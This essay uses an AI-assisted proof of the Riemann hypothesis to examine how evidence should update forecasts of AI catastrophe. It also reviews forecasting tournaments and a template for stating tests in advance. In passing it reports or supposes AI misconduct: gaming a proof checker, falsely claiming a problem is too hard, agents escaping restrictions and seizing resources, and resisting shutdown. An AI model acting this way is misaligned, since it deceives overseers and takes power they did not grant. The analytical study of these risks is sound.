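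A computer check can mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement from the intended one, or if the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both problems. Volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false result. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files finished without errors on the same day, 21 November.

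In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes a collaboration in which he chose the general approach, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a result on 6 October to 16 November.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Days before, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the hypothesis, before the end of the year. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05 percent.

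Some of these forecasts failed worse than others. The superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance, so the proof was only a moderate surprise for them. The Metaculus figure was also somewhat out of date, because many forecasters there don't update their estimates, and it had already come down from the 2040s since July. By then, AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that when a dinner companion asked him on 19 November whether a full proof was still several years away, he advised the companion not to be sure of such things any more.

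Some people then overcorrected. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the betting market price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 within a week. That rise would be justified only if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low.

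### Three predictions in one symbol

People who called an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign could have meant that it would show AI was near a dangerous level of capability, that a system able to find a proof would pursue resources or power, or that catastrophe would follow soon. Any one of these predictions could be wrong even if the others were right.

The early proof is evidence that AI is closer to a dangerous level than most forecasters thought. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. Häggström agrees, because mathematics has a lot in common with AI research. But nobody has yet observed these methods speeding up AI research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed covers the months before Alpöge finished, so it can't show what the methods will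 add.

One could reply that the hypothesis was easier than people thought. Soares accepts this but answers that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may also turn out to be "easier than expected". Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, could support the reply. If the proof holds up, the problem was within reach of a single determined person. But Masullo says the manuscript has a number of problems and is far from ready.

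Minsky's story makes an unusually sharp prediction about the pursuit of power, because his machine takes over the Earth before it finds the proof. Claude helped to find the proof without taking over the Earth, so the literal story did not come true. This is weaker evidence against the general idea that an AI will seek power to achieve its goals. Minsky's machine seized computers because it did not have enough of them, whereas Claude evidently did not need more than its users gave it. The proof was also not Claude's only ultimate goal, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 against the mistake of giving an AI a single goal of that kind.

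The checks on the proof provide better evidence of good conduct. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to "prove" something false. A model that aimed only to pass the check could therefore have exploited such a flaw, but the independent checkers found no sign that Claude did. This is evidence about only one finished proof, though, and if Claude had been caught cheating on other problems, those attempts would not have become famous proofs.

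Snider relies partly on the lack of any news that Claude broke into other people's computers during the work, but two weeks without such news is weak evidence that it didn't happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began escaping their restrictions in May and that the company did not begin to explain until the end of July. Those agents also tried to acquire resources, so the prediction has some support from other AI systems, though none from Claude.

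The prediction of a quick catastrophe has had the least time to fail. Aaronson mentions that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within 18 months, and that it is equally likely to come in any week of that period. They should lower their estimate to 49.4 percent after two quiet weeks, 25 percent after a quiet year, and zero after 18 quiet months. The prediction by Aaronson's acquaintances is useful to their critics because it has a deadline, no later than May 2028.

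### What each interpretation required beforehand

Yudkowsky's "coal mine canary" has the advantage that he named it in writing almost two years early. He points out that when AI solved other famous problems, people could reasonably ask whether it had solved only the ones that happened to be easy for a machine, and that this objection is much weaker for a problem people chose in advance.

A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears when there is no danger. To make his interpretation principled, Yudkowsky would have had to say how likely an AI proof was if AI were still far from dangerous. If a proof is ten times as likely when danger is near, someone who put the chance of near danger at 20 percent should raise it to 71 percent after seeing one. If a proof is only twice as likely, they should raise it to 33 percent. He should also have become very slightly less worried during the months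 when no proof appeared. His present warning, that the threat may come in the "unpredictably immediate future", has no deadline. He could fix this by naming an advance in AI research that he expects the same methods to produce, and a date by which he would be surprised not to see it.

Mowshowitz titles one part of his article "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". This is right for the first two weeks, as the calculation with an 18-month deadline shows. Taking little reassurance from survival would have been principled for anyone who said beforehand that the proof would probably come before AI could do the feared harm, which is a form of the threshold hypothesis, but not for someone who had expected the AI that proved the theorem to be the dangerous one. The fact that the dead can't observe anything doesn't justify it either, since survival counts as ordinary evidence. Someone barely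 reassured by two quiet weeks should be considerably more reassured by two quiet years, particularly if AI keeps improving.

Snider doesn't think the proof makes doom more likely. He considers it fortunate that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the wider world. He also sees no sign of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. This interpretation would be principled only if he had said before November that honest, persistent work on a hard theorem would reassure him, and that he would become more worried if Claude cheated or gave up too easily. He describes such failures, but in an article he wrote after the proof. For example, he thinks Alpöge would not have noticed if Claude had falsely said the problem was beyond its abilities.

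The idea that AI mathematicians are a relatively safe kind of AI has some earlier support. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an online essay about ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, quotes an acknowledgment, made without claiming that such a proof exists, that saving the world would be "a lot easier" if it required only a machine-readable proof. Snider hopes, more ambitiously, that an AI able to work through 175,000 files of mathematics could do the same for AI safety research.

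A commenter under his article replies that this depends on how hard reliable alignment is. If it is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news, but if it is much harder or impossible, a superhuman researcher will not help. Also, Lean could check every step of Alpöge's proof, but no comparable program can certify that an AI is safe.

Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". He offers this as the more comforting of two possibilities, alongside a frightening one, so he commits to little. Anyone who firmly believes it should already have predicted that AI would advance much faster where computers can check the answers.

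In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus, who is generally sceptical of claims about AI, says he predicted in a 2024 post that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He adds that the proof relied on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He deserves credit if the prediction holds up. But it offers limited comfort about AI research, because programmers can also measure whether a new method trains a model faster. His comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also understates how broad the new systems are, since Deep Blue could only play chess and people use Claude for programming and much else.

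### An update in two parts

Snider and Yudkowsky can each be right about their part of the evidence, because the early date raises the estimate of risk and the orderly work lowers it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine.

Suppose someone estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035. They give a 50 percent chance that AI able to take over the world will exist by then, a 40 percent chance that such an AI would seek power in ways nobody intended, and a 50 percent chance that it would succeed. Their estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

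The proof's early date raises their estimate that AI able to take over the world will exist by 2035 from 50 to 75 percent. They think a proof in 2026 had a 12 percent chance if such AI will exist by 2035 and a 4 percent chance if it won't, so the proof is three times as likely in the first case. The total rises from 10 to 15 percent.

How much the AI's orderly behaviour should lower an estimate of power-seeking depends on how likely a power-seeking AI would be to behave the same way. Consider someone who starts with a 40 percent chance that skill of this kind brings power-seeking, and who would give orderly behaviour a 90 percent chance if it does not. If they give the same behaviour an 80 percent chance from a power-seeking AI, because it had little to gain from misbehaving while it worked on a theorem, their estimate of power-seeking falls only to 37 percent. If they give it a 30 percent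 chance, their estimate falls to 18 percent.

| Chance, before the proof, that such AI exists by 2035 | Chance of orderly work from a power-seeking AI | Total before | After the early date | After the orderly work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 18% | 19% | 9% |

For the person who started at 50 percent, the total rises if they think a power-seeking AI had more than about a 49 percent chance of behaving this well, and otherwise falls. The 80 percent figure seems easier to defend, and if they use it, the proof should make them somewhat more worried.

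The early date should therefore most alarm people who thought powerful AI was far away. Someone who was already 90 percent sure it would exist by 2035 learns little from the date, so even a little reassurance cancels the added alarm. The same is true of anyone who is asking about catastrophe at any time, not just by 2035, and was already almost certain that powerful AI would arrive eventually. For them, the proof changes when they expect the danger more than how large they think it is. This may explain part of the disagreement between Snider and the people he is answering.

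Anyone who chooses the 30 percent figure would have had to raise their estimate of power-seeking from 40 to 82 percent if Claude had behaved badly. With the 80 percent figure, the estimate would have risen only to 57 percent. Someone who would have dismissed bad behaviour as an ordinary software fault therefore can't claim much reassurance from good behaviour.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an earlier date gives people less time to make AI safe. If that raised the chance of power-seeking, before accounting for Claude's behaviour, from 40 to 45 percent, the total in the first row would be 16 percent instead of 14.

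It also assumes that the proof is informative about AI outside mathematics. If Williams's more comforting possibility is correct, the early date is weaker evidence that AI able to take over the world is close, and good behaviour in mathematics is weaker evidence about what such an AI would do. Critics can't say that Claude's skill is confined to mathematics but its good character isn't, and pessimists need an argument to claim the reverse.

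### Sceptics and the meaning of creativity

Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström at a social gathering that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström tells the story in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) as an example of moving the goalposts. He does not say what the researcher had predicted before the proof, so the charge rests on an anecdote about one unnamed person.

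Asking good questions is part of mathematics, and someone could sensibly have said years ago that it matters more than answering them. But no AI, however creative, could by now have passed a test that requires posing a question with the prestige of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström points out that a question acquires such prestige only after mathematicians have struggled with it for years, while AI has been able to do independent research for less than one. In a fairer test, mathematicians would rate new questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the sceptic would say in advance what result would count.

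A sceptic who changes the test should also become less confident. Suppose they were 90 percent sure that AI lacked the creativity for deep mathematics. They gave an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis by the end of 2026 a 1 percent chance if they were right about this and a 10 percent chance if they were wrong. After the proof, they should be only 47 percent sure. Redefining creativity does not restore their earlier confidence, because they used the old definition to make the prediction.

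Marcus gives sceptics a reason to lose less confidence. He says current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's talent was essential. A sceptic who thought a brilliant mathematician could get such a proof out of an uncreative machine might have put the chance of one at 5 percent instead of 1, and their confidence would then fall only to 82 percent. But they should have used the higher figure before the proof appeared. According to Häggström, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of "misleading" the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve the hypothesis. That ambition now looks reasonable, even if a person had to help. Marcus could make his present view testable by saying how much he would change his mind if an AI solved a similarly important problem without expert guidance.

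Others have changed the meaning of "proof". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. The demand for insight predates the AI proof, since Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. The AI proof could also come to meet the philosophers' standard. Rubinstein has already drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, though it leaves thirteen steps unproved, and mathematicians may eventually turn the code into something they can teach.

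However, the new definition doesn't answer the warning about AI. Yudkowsky and Sutherland were worried about what an AI able to settle the hypothesis could do, and such an AI is no less capable just because people struggle to follow its reasoning. If anything, AI systems are harder to supervise when people can verify their results but not understand them.

Häggström has a better record than most on this subject, but his success is modest. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. He thought AI was more likely and added that if anything happened in the near term, he believed AI would be involved. He correctly predicted that an AI would solve it but did not say when.

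## Forecasters who said beforehand what would change their minds

Most people who argued over the Riemann proof worked out what it meant only after they had seen it. In studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, forecasters on both sides of the AI debate wrote down in advance which events would change their estimate of the risk, and by how much.

### The 2022 tournament

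The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute report that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The participants went through four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed these stages to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

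The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Their forecasts for the near future were much closer. For example, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

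### Eleven on each side

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested that suspicion with a smaller group. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

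They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or almost no economy, in both cases for a million years. Carlsmith's definition is broader because it can include people surviving but permanently losing power to AI.

The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. Each side could summarise the other's case much as the other side would have put it, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

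The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population, the worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

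### How to find an informative question

Participants and researchers thought of about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all of them due to happen by 2030 or not at all. For the most promising few dozen, each person estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer:

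value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

U is the catastrophe and C is the event. D measures how far a new estimate q is from the old estimate p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her risk estimate would rise to 28 percent if that happened and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't. The value of this question is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question provides about 2 percent of the most she could learn. That was a fairly good score in this study.

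A dramatic event can score badly because it is unlikely. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two large disasters, the second worse than the first, but they put the chance of this happening by 2030 at only 0.25 percent.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1 percent if the median superforecaster reached 5 percent. Trusting well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but somebody still has to say what evidence would persuade those colleagues.

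The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In a typical pair, the worried participant put the risk at 22.9 percent and the sceptic put it at 0.2 percent. Their gap would widen to about 30 points if the answer was yes and shrink to about 19 if it was no. Weighting these gaps by how likely the pair thought each answer was gives an expected gap of 21.5 points, only about one point less than before.

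The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* offers a reason no question did better. If two people knew of an event that would probably settle their argument, they would already disagree less.

### The mathematics question from 2023

Another question was whether AI would, by 2030, find the key parts of a solution to a famous unsolved problem. The Collatz conjecture, the remaining Millennium problems and the open problems on David Hilbert's list all counted. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so this has now happened.

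In 2023 the median sceptic gave the event a 20 percent chance of happening, and the median worried participant gave it 10 percent. Neither group thought it would change their estimates of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent if the event happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The worried group's was 20 percent if it happened and 23.75 percent if it didn't, so if anything they expected to find it slightly reassuring.

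Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, and differences this small may be noise. But neither group saw an AI solution as the alarm that Yudkowsky named in 2024. A participant who is now much more frightened because of the proof should be able to say what has changed since 2023. One good answer is that the proof came in 2026, although one as late as 2030 would have counted.

The sceptics in the study also said their estimate of catastrophe would double to 0.2 percent if AI beat a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. That is not yet a win over a team, but the sceptics had given such a win only a 19 percent chance.

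### How the forecasts have turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
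| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts' probability for the whole set of outcomes was about 65 times the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because they all depended on the same advances in language models, but the experts clearly had the more accurate view of AI progress.

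Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on some questions, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of any long-term risk. This is weak evidence, since most participants had similar scores and many of the questions were not about AI, but it gives neither side grounds to claim that the better forecasters share its view.

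The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts gave a 60 percent chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both groups had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact since the previous summer, superforecasters by more.

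That October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

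Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would do this was about 2054.

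Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, whose forecasters did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Todd was right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of AI researchers. Of the milestones he could grade from the 2016 survey, the researchers had placed six too early and six too late. In the 2022 survey, they placed nine too late and none too early, and some of the nine had already happened when the survey was taken.

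### Why forecasting AI progress well doesn't settle the risk

The people who expected faster progress have mostly been right, and many of them also worry about catastrophe. How much their record on progress should make us trust them about catastrophe depends on why the sceptics thought the risk was low.

Suppose a sceptic sees a 5 percent chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that such an AI would kill everyone. If faster progress raises the first figure to 50 percent, their overall estimate of the risk should rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. A sceptic who already expected such AI, and doubted only that it would kill everyone, has little reason to change their estimate.

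Rosenberg and colleagues found both kinds of reasoning among sceptics. Some argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become that dangerous, and the past three years should have made them less comfortable with that view. Others thought that killing every human is extremely hard, or that people would notice the danger and fix it, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence about either. The median sceptic already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent.

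The 2026 panel shows the same separation between timelines and expected effects. Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts do, but 70 percent of them think AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts.

### What AI 2027's authors and their critics agree on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, they and the AI 2027 team tried to find near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, a two-day workshop produced none. That November, the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

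Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Both thought "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything top humans can do but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems.

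Some of these shared predictions already look doubtful. Both sides predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. They also predicted that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, though not dramatically. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, but nobody defined "dramatically", so it is unclear whether this contradicts the prediction. Because both sides made these predictions, their failure wouldn't show which side is right.

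Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "the normal technology view has failed" if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They also wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the work of building better ones. A commenter quoted in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* says Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and he set no success rate, so people could still argue about whether today's AI agents qualify.

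AI 2027 was less explicit, but it implies a test. It predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If that automation comes and progress continues at its old pace, the scenario was wrong about its most important step. Its forecasters also thought it more likely than not that AI would automate its own research and reach superintelligence within a decade, so reaching late 2035 without that happening would count against their view.

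### When both sides accept the test

Two people may still disagree widely after a clear test, even if they accept the same probabilities for it. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 25 percent and another at 1 percent. They agree that some event has a 60 percent chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the event happens, the first person moves to 50 percent and the second to about 3 percent. If it doesn't, they move to about 14 percent and 0.5 percent.

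Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree. The first person's odds were 33 times the second's before the test, and they remain so afterwards, whatever the result. The gap in percentage points widens if the event happens and narrows if it doesn't.

More tests would eventually bring their estimates together. After three independent events, the estimates would be 90 and 21 percent, and after eight, both would be above 98 percent. But independent tests are hard to find when the same few companies build all the leading models, and it would be unwise to wait for eight warnings.

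Real disputes are harder still, because people rarely agree on the probabilities. In the typical pair from the 2023 study, the worried participant's answers imply that METR's finding was about 1.5 times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. The sceptic's answers imply that it was only 1.1 times as likely. Some worried participants thought the finding would be good news, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time.

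People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the study thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity the same way they would to a 25 percent chance.

### A form for writing a test in advance

An agreed test at least lets others predict each forecaster's later estimate and check whether the forecaster kept to it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot study, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from certain hypothetical events.

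The form below applies the idea to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. The disputed claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | An outside evaluator with access to a leading AI company concludes that the company would do better research with only its AI than with the world's best human researchers and no AI |
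| Deadline | 31 December 2028 for the milestone, then 12 months for the observation |
| Observation | Evaluators confirm that an AI system took money or computing power without permission and kept using it for a week after staff tried to stop it |
| Probability of the observation | 40% if the claim is true, 10% if it is false |
| Estimates if it happens | 25% becomes 57%, and 1% becomes 3.9% |
| Estimates if it doesn't | 25% becomes 18%, and 1% becomes 0.7% |

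The wording needs this much detail because small changes can shift people's answers by decades. In the 2016 survey that Alexander describes, researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2138.

The two people should write down their estimates again on the day the evaluator announces the milestone, because reaching it may already have changed what they believe. If 2028 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the test lapses. Both should then expect powerful AI somewhat later, but they will have learned little about how it would behave.

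They also need to decide how to interpret a year with no reported incidents, since a company may disclose an incident late, as OpenAI did in 2026, or not at all. If evaluators would hear about only three quarters of such incidents, the probabilities of a report fall to 30 and 7.5 percent, and a year without one would lower the first person's estimate to 20 percent instead of 18.
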